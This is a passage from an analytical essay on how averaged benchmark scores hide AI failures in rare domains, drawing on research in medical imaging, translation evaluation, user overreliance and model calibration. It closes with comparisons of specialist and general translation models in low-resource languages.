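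In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) gave the name "hidden stratification" to a problem they found in medical data. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually and clinically distinct kinds of case. If nobody has labelled these separately, a system can do well on lung cancer overall but badly on one kind.

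Their most striking example was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They measured how well an existing chest X-ray model separated images with the condition from images without it. It scored 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist then reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the patients it had missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on cases with a drain, which doctors had already diagnosed and treated, but only 0.77 on those without, where the patients were untreated and their lives were in danger.

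About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, so the treated cases dominated the score. In an emergency department the proportions would probably be reversed, because patients usually arrive untreated.

The model was a specialist, built to read chest X-rays, so specialists can have hidden weaknesses too. An office that replaces a specialist may be removing a failure it never knew about, which is a reason to compare both systems in the tail domain.

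Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured such failures by worst-group accuracy, a system's accuracy in the group where it does worst. They pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appeared on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A model trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% in its worst group.

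They then trained a model to reduce the error of whichever group was doing worst, with a strong penalty that kept it from memorising the training images. Its accuracy was 84.6% in the worst group and 96.6% on average. A buyer who compared averages would choose the first model, which scored 0.7 points higher on average but almost 25 points lower in the worst group. The second model's training required the developers to know which group each training image belonged to.

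### What recent tests by subgroup find

Large gaps persist in newer tests. *CIFA* (2026) audits face-analysis systems by searching for weak subgroups defined by combinations of attributes and circumstances. On one dataset, a standard model scored 92.34% overall and 65.91% in the worst subgroup. Replacing it with a newer type of model raised both scores, to 93.67% and 74.19%. On another dataset, the same change slightly raised the average but slightly lowered the worst subgroup's score. A higher average is therefore some evidence that the worst subgroup has improved, but it can't replace testing that subgroup directly.

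In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) divided 68,371 language model answers, which users had rated for satisfaction, into 63 domains by model and type of conversation. When they estimated satisfaction from a sample of the ratings, the domains with the least precise estimates also tended to have the lowest satisfaction.

Even testers who report results by subgroup have to choose how to combine them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways. A micro-average counts every case equally, a macro-average counts every group equally, and worst-group reporting gives only the lowest score. In the invented office, the choice decides the winner:

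| | Specialist | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-average | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Macro-average | 90.5% | 78.0% |
| Worst group | 88.0% | 60.0% |

The paper argues that none of the three is right for every purpose. A macro-average of these two groups gives each rare case about 32 times the weight of a common one, which may be far too much or too little.

The lowest score among many domains can also make a system look worse than it is, because some domains will score low by chance. Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 88% in each of 30 domains, and testers try 15 cases in each. At least one domain will more likely than not score 67% or less. Testing more cases per domain reduces this effect, but only gradually. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns language models that stand in for survey respondents, warns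 that a subgroup of thirty people cannot support a strong conclusion either way. A score of 60% on 30 cases is compatible with a true accuracy from about 42% to 75%.

### When the measuring instrument fails too

The examples so far depend on testers being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. This may be harder in a tail domain, for much the same reasons that the domain is hard for the model. The best evidence comes from translation, because researchers have compared automatic metrics, LLM judges and human graders across many languages.

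WMT, an annual translation competition, ranks systems with several automatic measures before people grade a selection of the systems. Some of these measures are models trained on human ratings, and others are LLM judges. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) left out both kinds for Bhojpuri and Maasai because nobody had established that they work for those languages. They instead used chrF++, which measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with that of a human reference translation. It can penalise a good translation whose wording differs from the reference, and Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that it correlates poorly with human judgement.

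A weak metric also affects which systems people check. The competition could not afford human grading for every system, and the automatic scores helped determine which ones received it. The automatic ranking was final for the rest. A system that translated Bhojpuri well but used unexpected wording might never have reached a human grader.

Human graders also disagree with one another. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured how far people and four language models agreed when grading translations. Agreement between people suffered most in languages with little data. For Maasai, it was very low both between people and between people and models. When qualified graders disagree about whether a translation is good, adding similar graders may average out some of the noise, but it doesn't settle what the correct grade is.

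Human graders agreed almost perfectly on the Egyptian Arabic translations, but the LLM judges were wrong. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead of Egyptian. The instructions required a score of zero for these translations, and the human graders gave them zero. The LLM judges had the same instructions but gave high scores because the meaning was accurate. Almaghout and colleagues describe this as a bias towards the variety with more training data. A judge and a translator can therefore share a bias, in which case the judge approves errors that the test should catch.

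This kind of bias doesn't shrink as the test grows. If a judge accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones, a domain with a true accuracy of 60% will score about 80%. Grading ten times as many cases will reduce the random variation around 80% but won't correct the bias.

Better judges do exist for well-resourced languages. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) combined three language models into a judge that matched expert linguists at finding errors in English–Russian translations, at about a twentieth of the cost. Several of their design choices also worked for five other language directions, which involved English, German, Chinese, Czech and Italian. This shows LLM judges can be excellent, but all of these languages have plenty of text and trained graders.

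Their method also depends on human expertise. It gives the judge examples of graded translations, and these improved its error detection consistently only when several experts had agreed on them. With lower-quality examples, the judge performed worse than with none. A language like Maasai lacks examples that experts have agreed on, so the judge is hardest to build where it would save the most expert labour that is in short supply.

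An average for a group of languages can also hide poor performance in one of them. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, gives separate results for Europe and for the Middle East and Asia. The model came first across all languages but second in the Middle East and Asia. The regional results are more informative than a single score, but the average for the Middle East and Asia could still hide a weak language in that group.

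### Stratified testing and its price

Stratified testing is a well-known remedy for small samples. The tester divides the cases into types and draws a set number from each, instead of letting the case mix decide. If the office in the example split the same 500 gradings into 250 common and 250 rare cases, a score of 60% on the rare ones would mean a true accuracy between about 54% and 66%, and the failure would be clear. The office could still calculate the overall average by weighting the common score by 97% and the rare score by 3%. Where people know the tail domain and can find and grade cases from it, premise 2 describes a careless test that they can improve.

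Testers must first find the rare cases, then grade them. If a domain makes up 3% of the work, collecting 250 of its cases would require about 8,300 cases in total, which is most of a year's records. Grading can be expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a collection of 510 contracts in 25 types that cost an estimated $2 million to label, or nearly $4,000 a contract, because it needed law students and experienced attorneys. Most tests need less detailed labelling, but adding 250 contracts of one rare type at that price would cost almost $1 million. An organisation may also have dozens of rare domains.

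Domains with high error weights need even more test cases. If the office wants to keep the rate of a serious mistake below one in a thousand, by the rule of three it needs about 3,000 cases from the tail domain without a failure. A hospital that sees 20 such patients a year would need 150 years to collect them. It would have to rely on simulated cases, pooled records from other hospitals, or keeping a specialist.

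Statistical methods can make scores from a small sample more accurate. Kawano and colleagues sampled a tenth of a benchmark of 9,324 questions in 34 types, which left about 27 questions per type. When they scored each type separately, the typical error was about 8 percentage points. They reduced it to about 6 by smoothing, which moves each score towards a prediction based on other information, such as how earlier models did on the same questions. Smoothing moves a score most when there are few graded cases.

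Smoothing makes estimates more accurate overall, but it can partly hide a failure in a domain that is unlike the rest. Suppose the office's 15 rare cases score 60%, while results in similar domains suggest 90%, and domains usually differ from such predictions by about 10 points. The standard formula then gives an estimate of about 78%. That would be a reasonable compromise if the low score were bad luck, but in this example performance in the domain really is poor, so the estimate is too high.

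Relying on complaints would be even cheaper, but it biases the sample. Kawano and colleagues simulated a test in which answers that users had rejected were about twice as likely as others to reach the grader. The resulting bias did not go away as the sample grew. In a tail domain the bias may run in the opposite direction, because people don't complain about errors they can't recognise. Reviewers would then see few of the worst failures.

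### Subgroups that nobody has named

Stratified testing requires a list of domains to test. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) proposes letting users of public leaderboards choose which kinds of task count, which helps users who know what to ask for. But standard benchmarks may have no questions in the domain a user needs. Badhe and colleagues observe that benchmark builders often take questions from standard exams or Wikipedia-based trivia, which leaves out local histories, indigenous knowledge of plants and niche technical specifications.

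Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find hidden subgroups. An expert can list and label all the important kinds of case in advance, but this is laborious and misses any kind the expert doesn't think of. An auditor can look for patterns in the errors, which is how the radiologist spotted the missing chest drains, but is less likely to recognise a pattern that appears only once or twice in the test. Software can sort the cases into clusters and flag those with many errors. Clustering partly recovered the chest-drain problem, with drains in 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error one, but it did not usefully separate the cases in a second set of X-rays.

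Later work on medical images still faces this difficulty. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that important failures don't always match the categories that developers have on record, so dividing results by age, sex or hospital may miss them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a further problem with clustering, which usually groups cases by a model's internal representations. Training tends to remove variation that seems irrelevant to the model's task, and if the representations no longer distinguish two kinds of case, clustering can't separate them. Dalla Riva's account of why models merge rare distinctions raises the same concern about language models.

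Testers can at least estimate how often a new kind of failure will appear, using a basic method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 500 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 12 in 500. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that lets testers check the result after every case and stop once the chance is low enough. The researchers tried it on records of AI agents writing software, which contained 538 kinds of failure. They needed about 3,000 labelled sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind in the next session was below 10%.

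Li and colleagues point out that the method doesn't account for how much harm a failure does. It also gives a result for the whole case mix, so a small domain has little effect on it. In the invented office, rare cases make up only 3% of the work. A certificate that new kinds of failure occur in fewer than 10% of cases could be valid even if the testers had never seen a rare case and the general model got all of them wrong.

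## Relying on a system whose weak spots are not visible

If testers miss a weak domain, users might still notice it. A client might query an odd sentence in a translation, or a patient might check a dose with a pharmacist. According to premise 3, the people affected by the errors can't recognize them, so they never raise these concerns. Whether that is true depends on how much users know about the subject and whether the answers show any sign of doubt.

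### A bridge with uneven spans

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans models the choice facing someone who knows how good a system is on average but not where it fails. He starts with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The longer spans sag more, so they are more dangerous.

The average span is 5 metres. But anyone who crosses walks 8 metres on a long span for every 2 metres on a short one, so 80% of the walk is on long spans. Weighted by distance walked, the average span is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who accepts an average of up to 6 metres would therefore cross if they used the first average but refuse if they used the second.

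Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In Gans's analogy, the pylons are things an AI model knows and the spans are the gaps between them. A benchmark with one question per gap measures the 5 metres, while users experience the 6.8 metres.

### From the bridge to an adoption rule

Gans then places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The model knows the right answer at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. Between two of these points, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. The true answers wander at random between the points, so the estimate gets less reliable further from what the model knows. The average error follows in three steps:

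1. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at distance s from one end is s(X − s)/X. This is zero at both ends and reaches X/4 in the middle. Its average over the gap is X/6.
2. The average gap is 1/λ long. A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, and the gap around it has an average length of 2/λ.
3. The mean error that users experience is therefore (1/6) × (2/λ) = 1/(3λ).

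Using the system is worth 1 − error/q, where q is the user's tolerance for error, and the alternative is worth 0. Tolerance is low when mistakes are serious or hard to check. A user who can't see where the gaps are has to accept or refuse the system as a whole. Its average value to this user is 1 − 1/(3λq), so they should adopt it only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

Suppose the known points are 3 units apart on average, so λ = 1/3 and the mean error is 1. A user with a tolerance of 0.8 would get an average payoff of 1 − 1/0.8 = −0.25 and should not use the system. A benchmark that weighted every gap equally would give a mean error of 0.5 and an expected payoff of +0.375. An organisation that trusted the benchmark would adopt a system that left its staff worse off.

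Suppose the developer doubles the density of known points. The mean error falls to 0.5 and the payoff really is +0.375, so the user should adopt the system. But the errors are just as uneven relative to their mean. At either density, about 4% of tasks have an expected error more than three times the mean. After adopting the system, the user would still have done better with the alternative on about 20% of tasks, but wouldn't know which ones.

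In Gans's other main result, the user can see the local error before deciding whether to rely on the answer. At the original density, where blind adoption fails, this user would rely on the system for just over half of tasks and get an average payoff of about 0.28. The system is the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from knowing when not to rely on it.

Although relative unevenness stays the same as known points become denser, errors above any fixed tolerance become rarer. At ten times the original density, errors on fewer than one task in 10,000 would exceed the tolerance of 0.8. A domain that stays weak as models grow therefore needs a different explanation, such as known points remaining sparse in one region, which Gans mentions as an extension. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) develops a theory in which training systematically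 gives some abilities too little optimization, so scaling alone need not close the gaps. Gu and colleagues' experiments on invented biographies fit that theory better than one of randomly scattered gaps.

Users can also learn from experience where a system fails. Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways, and that cautious users can stop learning. Someone who avoids using the system for a kind of task never finds out that a newer model handles it well. Users who can't see where a system is reliable can therefore use it too little as well as too much.

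Instruction doesn't always help either. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) describes an attempt to teach users which kinds of question a model fails on. Before the lesson, users predicted that the model would fail on 16 questions about moral scenarios, and afterwards on only 3. They may have taken the moral questions for sociology questions, which they had been taught were safe.

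### Where real use differs from the model

Gans assumes that tasks are spread evenly along the line. Real questions probably cluster in subjects that people often write about, which also have the most training data. If 90% of the walking were on the 2-metre spans and 10% on the 8-metre spans, the average span walked on would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 metres, well below the benchmark average of 5 metres. The effect of the inspection paradox would then be reversed, and the typical user would be safer than the benchmark average implies.

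Clustering does not help a person whose tasks all fall in a weak spot. Someone with a rare disease may ask about it in most conversations, and other users' good experiences won't reveal the problem. Clustering therefore concentrates a shared risk on a few people, whose complaints are easy to miss.

The other doubtful assumption is that the alternative has one fixed value. Gans's tolerance q equals (B − B₀)/c, where B is the value of a correct answer, B₀ the value of the alternative and c the loss from each unit of error. With B = 10 and c = 5, an alternative worth 6 gives a q of 0.8, as in the example above, and a system with a mean error of 0.5 is worth adopting. Where a specialist is worth 9, q falls to 0.2 and the same system is a bad choice. For someone who would otherwise get no help, B₀ is 0 and q is 2, so even the original system, with its mean error of 1, is worth using.

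A single value of q does not show these differences, so the adoption rule should be applied separately to each domain. It also does not show how much the alternative varies. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compared a leading language model with human experts on a data-analysis task that required writing code. The experts did better on average, and their results varied less.

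In the basic model, one large error is no worse than several small ones with the same total. Gans relaxes this assumption by adding an extra penalty for large errors. A user with high stakes may then prefer a system with worse average performance but fewer extreme failures, while a user with low stakes sensibly chooses the opposite.

### Goods whose quality the buyer never learns

Economists have long studied products whose quality buyers can't see in advance. In 1970, Phillip Nelson described experience goods, such as restaurant meals, which people can judge only after using them. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after use, or can judge only at great expense. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, and so can't tell whether the operation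 was necessary.

Mistakes in translation, medical advice and legal work are often hard for the user to see. A hospital that orders a leaflet in Amharic may have no staff who can read it. A patient who recovers after following advice might have recovered without it. A badly drafted contract clause does no harm until there is a dispute, which may be ten years away or never happen. Faults in computer code are often easier to notice, because a crash shows that something is wrong.

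George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons", an American term for bad used cars, explains what can happen to a market when only sellers know the quality. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad, so they offer a price that reflects the average quality. Owners of good cars find the price too low and withdraw. Average quality then falls, buyers offer even less, and in the extreme case trade stops. A careful translator faces a similar problem if clients can't tell a careful translation from a cheap one and therefore won't pay extra for it.

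Akerlof's seller knows that the car is bad, and a dishonest surgeon knows that the appendix was healthy. But a company that sells access to a general model may know no more than the buyer about how the model performs on marine insurance. In that case, the seller has nothing to disclose, so honesty alone can't solve the problem.

This also limits the usual remedies. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experiment on generative AI in credence goods markets, includes two of them. Verifiability lets the customer check what the expert provided, and liability makes the expert answerable for an inadequate service. Liability can give a seller a reason to look for weak domains, but no one can make a claim until someone has recognised the error.

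### Fluency as a misleading cue

Buyers of credence goods look for indirect signs of quality. In translation, an obvious one is whether the text reads well. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites earlier research in which people lost more trust in machine translation over clumsy wording than over errors of meaning, and judged overall quality by fluency.

Judging a translation by how well it reads used to be a reasonable shortcut, because a translator who misunderstood a text often produced awkward sentences. Suppose one translation in five is seriously wrong, and 70% of the wrong ones read badly, compared with 10% of the sound ones. A translation that reads well then has only about an 8% chance of being wrong. If a general model makes errors at the same rate but every translation reads well, the chance rises to 20%, and the client learns nothing from the style.

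*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) found that in translations of Galen, an ancient physician who wrote in Greek, critical errors were common in some technical passages even when the rest of the translation was adequate. Readers without Greek could not see these errors. The study suggests flagging passages for expert review by counting how often their terms occur in surviving Greek texts, a check that doesn't depend on how the English reads.

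There is also evidence that readers can spot most errors without the original. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), 325 of 333 reported errors (98%) were identifiable from the translated text alone. A mistranslation often makes a sentence sound absurd or contradict the sentences around it. But the total includes only errors that somebody reported, and major errors were more likely to need the original (6 of 149, compared with 2 of 184 minor ones). The people in the study were also looking for errors, so they were reading much more carefully than most people read a leaflet.

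### The jagged frontier experiment

The term "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues about a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group. The paper first circulated in 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2026. The frontier separates tasks where AI helps from tasks where it makes people's work worse. It is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides.

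The study involved 758 consultants, some working without AI and others with the April 2023 version of GPT-4. About half worked on 18 tasks for developing and marketing a new shoe. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders scored over 30% higher.

The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes containing details that changed the conclusion. The right brand was chosen by 84.5% of people working without AI, 70.6% of those given AI alone, and 60% of those given AI and a short training in using it. The training may have lowered accuracy by increasing people's trust in the tool, although the difference between the two AI groups was statistically weak.

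Graders who didn't know the right answer also scored each recommendation for coherence and persuasiveness. Using AI raised these scores whether the recommendation was right or wrong. Wrong answers written with AI scored roughly 7 out of 10 by the study's estimates, while correct answers written without it averaged about 6. A manager who judged them on presentation would often have chosen the wrong answer.

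The participants were professionals working in their own field, so expertise doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors in a convincing answer. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested only one task outside the frontier, and they designed it so that GPT-4 would fail without human guidance. The experiment therefore can't show how common such tasks are, and a current model might solve this one.

### Whether users detect errors outside their expertise

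Users do notice some mistakes. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents said they had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. The survey couldn't count the errors they missed.

Experiments can test whether people rely on a system's wrong answers, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult two-choice questions in subjects such as physics and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model. In the earlier conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

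When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. People could not generally tell which model was misleading them. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already very confident of their own answer.

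The researchers had told the model to argue for false answers, instead of studying its unintended mistakes, and had chosen questions that people found hard. Both choices probably made the errors harder to resist. But the results depended on feedback, which the buyer of a credence good lacks.

Another experiment let people use an AI assistant to answer questions about videos. In the last round, the researchers silently replaced the assistant with one that gave wrong answers. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports that accuracy fell to around 20% on questions where participants had not watched the relevant part of the video, but their confidence stayed roughly the same.

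Lack of background knowledge also limits what people can do with AI in a neighbouring profession. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) studied this at a large British firm in *The GenAI Wall Effect*. According to Business Report's *The ‘AI wall’ is real, and it’s limiting what workers can do*, marketers with AI nearly matched professional writers at developing ideas for articles, but expertise still mattered in writing them. Staff whose work was furthest from writing gained little. The experiment measured the quality of the work, so it is only indirect evidence about whether people noticed its flaws.

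Explanations can make an AI system's errors harder to detect. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested different aids for checking data that an AI tool had extracted from documents. Explanations written by a language model let people work quickly but made them less likely to detect errors, and there were early signs that this effect was worse for complex answers.

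In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who had no idea how to solve a problem did better with an explanation than with the solution alone. Arguments for and against an answer helped them about as much as a summary of the model's reasoning and led them to accept fewer wrong answers.

### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

A well-calibrated system could warn even users who know nothing about the subject when an answer may be wrong. At present, people tend to assume that the system is better than it is. According to UC Irvine's summary (2025) of research by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, people generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) calls the mismatch between people's confidence and the model's the "calibration gap".

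Models can express confidence in several ways. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging. One of these can be well calibrated while another is not. Users usually see only the model's text, so well-calibrated probabilities don't help them unless the product displays them.

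Calibration is also averaged over many answers, so it can hide a weak domain just as an accuracy score can. Suppose the general model in the invented office stated 95% confidence in every case. It would be almost perfectly calibrated overall, because it is right 94.9% of the time. But it is right only 60% of the time in the rare cases, so it would be overconfident there by 35 percentage points.

Recent measurements suggest that models tend to be most overconfident on difficult material. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people often are.

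In one test, models had to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and state the chance that the guess was within a set margin. The researchers could calculate the true chance from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Over the whole test, models built to reason before answering did much better than the others. Their confidence averaged 53.5% against a true chance of 54.2%, while the other models' confidence averaged 66.5% against a true chance of 52.8%.

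Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that guessed among four options and stated 25% each time would score 0.1875.

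Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, despite being one of the newest models. A buyer who switches to a cheaper model from the same family may therefore lose much of the warning signal.

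One category of questions resembled the recall of rare facts, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter book. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on these, while Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in every category. Some current models can therefore signal when they lack an obscure detail. But a question about a local court's filing rules may look like an ordinary legal question, without the obvious obscurity of the Harry Potter example.

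Languages with little training data provide a more direct test. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions made them more confident in such languages without making them more accurate, even when the extra training did not include those languages. Improving a model in common languages can therefore remove the low confidence that might have warned users about errors in less common ones.

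Developers can train models to be less overconfident. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports results for a small open model, Llama-3-8B, on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Training reduced the share of wrong answers in which the model stated more than 50% confidence from 84.8% to 13.3% on one set and from 92.2% to 4.0% on the other. Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 28.0% on the first set and barely changed on the second, so the model had mainly become better at signalling when its answers might be wrong.

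## Translation: common languages, rare languages and critical texts

Translation is a good first test of premise 1 because researchers can count its tail domains. The world has about 7,000 languages. Researchers can compare a general model with a specialist on the same text in any language that has a test set, but many languages have none. *Nsanku* (2026) evaluated 19 language models on 43 Ghanaian languages and reported that the major multilingual benchmarks had covered only one of those languages, Twi.

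Besides rare languages, the special cases in translation include critical texts, in which a single wrong word can do serious harm. A hospital's discharge instructions are critical even when the patient speaks a common language such as Spanish. The evidence on rare languages is far better than the evidence on critical texts.

### Specialist models, commercial services and general models

Dedicated translation models only translate, and developers traditionally trained them on parallel text, which pairs documents with their translations. Meta's NLLB (No Language Left Behind) extended this approach to 200 languages. Commercial services such as DeepL, Google Translate and Microsoft Translator usually don't show customers which model produced a translation. Users can ask a general model in ordinary words for a translation and add instructions, such as to use a formal tone.

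Many new specialist translators begin as general models. Cohere made the model described in *North Small Translate* by training its general model Command A+ further on translation. Both have 218 billion parameters, so comparing them shows what specialisation adds at a fixed size. On texts from WMT26, the 2026 round of the annual translation competition, an LLM judge gave Command A+ 76.5 out of 100 and the specialist 83.6. Mistral Large 3, a general model three times as large, scored 81.6, DeepL 81.4 and Google Translate 68.2. Cohere ran the test itself and left out systems with a trillion or more parameters, which excludes the largest general models.

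Specialising a model can also create new weaknesses. In one stage of training, Cohere rewarded its model for translations that an LLM judge scored highly. The average score over 14 languages barely changed, from 80.1 to 80.0, but quality fell in a few languages with little data because the judge was weak in them. Cohere noticed and added another stage, which raised the average to 81.8.

### Languages a model can read but not write

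*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of translation models from Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages. The team started from the general model Llama 3, enlarged its vocabulary to handle neglected scripts better, and trained it further on text in many languages. The resulting specialist models have 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and all of them matched or beat a general model with 70 billion. The paper suggests that specialisation may be a more reliable way to achieve good multilingual translation than scale. That fits the earlier evidence on fixed budgets, although today's leading general models are far stronger than the 70-billion-parameter model used for comparison.

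The direction of translation also matters. When Alastruey and colleagues tested translation of the Bible from English into 1,560 languages, many general models failed to produce anything remotely similar to the target, though they could often interpret text in those languages. Similarly, an English speaker who has never studied Dutch can probably work out "de kat drinkt melk" but could not have written it. Related languages, names and context help a reader guess the meaning, but writing requires knowing the right words, endings and spellings.

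A clinic might therefore use a general model to understand a patient's message but send back a translated reply that the patient cannot read. Averaging the test scores for the two translation directions would partly hide this problem.

Meta's specialist models also have limits. They roughly doubled the number of languages that models understand well enough, from about 200 to over 400, and can translate into about 1,200 at better than a trivial level. The paper's abstract describes understanding as close to solved for all 1,600 languages, which is hard to reconcile with a count of just over 400. Good results on the Bible are also weak evidence of how well a model would translate a leaflet on insulin.

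A model that can't write a language may write a neighbouring one instead. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) had seven models translate the WMT26 texts, then used software to pick the translation of each document with the best scores on automatic metrics. For Kazakh, 54 of the 198 chosen translations were in the wrong language, 51 of them in Russian. For Belarusian, 63 of 198 were in Ukrainian or Russian. The metrics scored fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations. Kazakh isn't related to Russian, but both are usually written in Cyrillic, so a hospital clerk who reads neither could easily hand out the wrong leaflet.

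A little specialist data can help a lot in such languages. Sälevä and Lignos, in *How multilingual are multilingual LLMs?*, tested translation between Finnish and Northern Sámi, an indigenous language of northern Scandinavia. They found mainstream multilingual models unsuitable without further training, whatever the generation settings, but fine-tuning on even a fairly small amount of parallel text was very useful in both directions.

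### Current general models against Tencent's specialists

Stronger general models change the comparison with specialists for languages that have at least a moderate amount of text. In November 2026, *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) compared Tencent's new specialist models with commercial services and with general models, several of them in thinking mode. Tencent also made the main measure, TransRubric, in which two LLM judges mark errors and give a score out of 100. The paper also reported GEMBA, a simpler LLM-based score that uses a different judge.

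Each cell below gives the TransRubric score, then the GEMBA score. The minority languages are Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian in its traditional script, Kazakh in Arabic script, and Cantonese, each paired with Mandarin.

| | Chinese with 32 other languages | Chinese with 64 lower-resource languages | Minority languages of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3 (specialist) | 94.1 / 90.7 | 91.5 / 86.6 | 83.9 / 70.2 |
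| Hy-MT2 (older specialist) | 90.4 / 90.4 | 63.9 / 66.4 | 79.5 / 69.6 |
| iFlytek (commercial service) | 86.8 / 85.3 | 77.8 / 76.3 | 76.8 / 63.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, thinking | 94.1 / 91.2 | 93.8 / 88.7 | 92.1 / 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking | 94.1 / 92.3 | 93.9 / 90.1 | 90.6 / 70.2 |
| GLM-5.3, thinking | 94.9 / 91.8 | 93.5 / 88.2 | 71.4 / 60.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93.0 / 90.8 | 89.0 / 85.7 | 76.9 / 68.5 |
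| Kimi K3.1 Pro, thinking | 95.3 / 92.1 | 94.3 / 89.0 | 90.9 / 68.1 |

In the 64 lower-resource languages, every general model shown in thinking mode beats the best specialist on both measures. This is strong evidence against premise 1 for those languages, especially since the specialist's own developer ran the test. The specialist's advantage is that it needs less compute, because it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token and writes no intermediate reasoning. Among models without thinking mode, it had the best average score across all benchmarks.

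A specialist model's weak area may just be the languages its developer left out. Hy-MT2 covers 38 languages, and its score falls from 90.4 to 63.9 on the 64 languages outside that set. The smallest version (1.8 billion parameters) falls from 80.8 to 24.4. Tencent expanded coverage to 102 languages in Hy-MT3, and the large model's score rose to 91.5. An organisation that replaced Hy-MT2 with a strong general model would gain most in these rare languages, where people worried about losing depth would expect it to lose most.

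General models that score about the same in common languages can differ greatly in rare ones. GLM-5.3 scores slightly higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the ordinary Chinese pairs, but on China's minority languages it falls to 71.4 while GPT-6.1 Sol stays at 92.1. Some of that fall may come from missing answers, which TransRubric counts as zero, but GLM-5.3 is also well behind on GEMBA.

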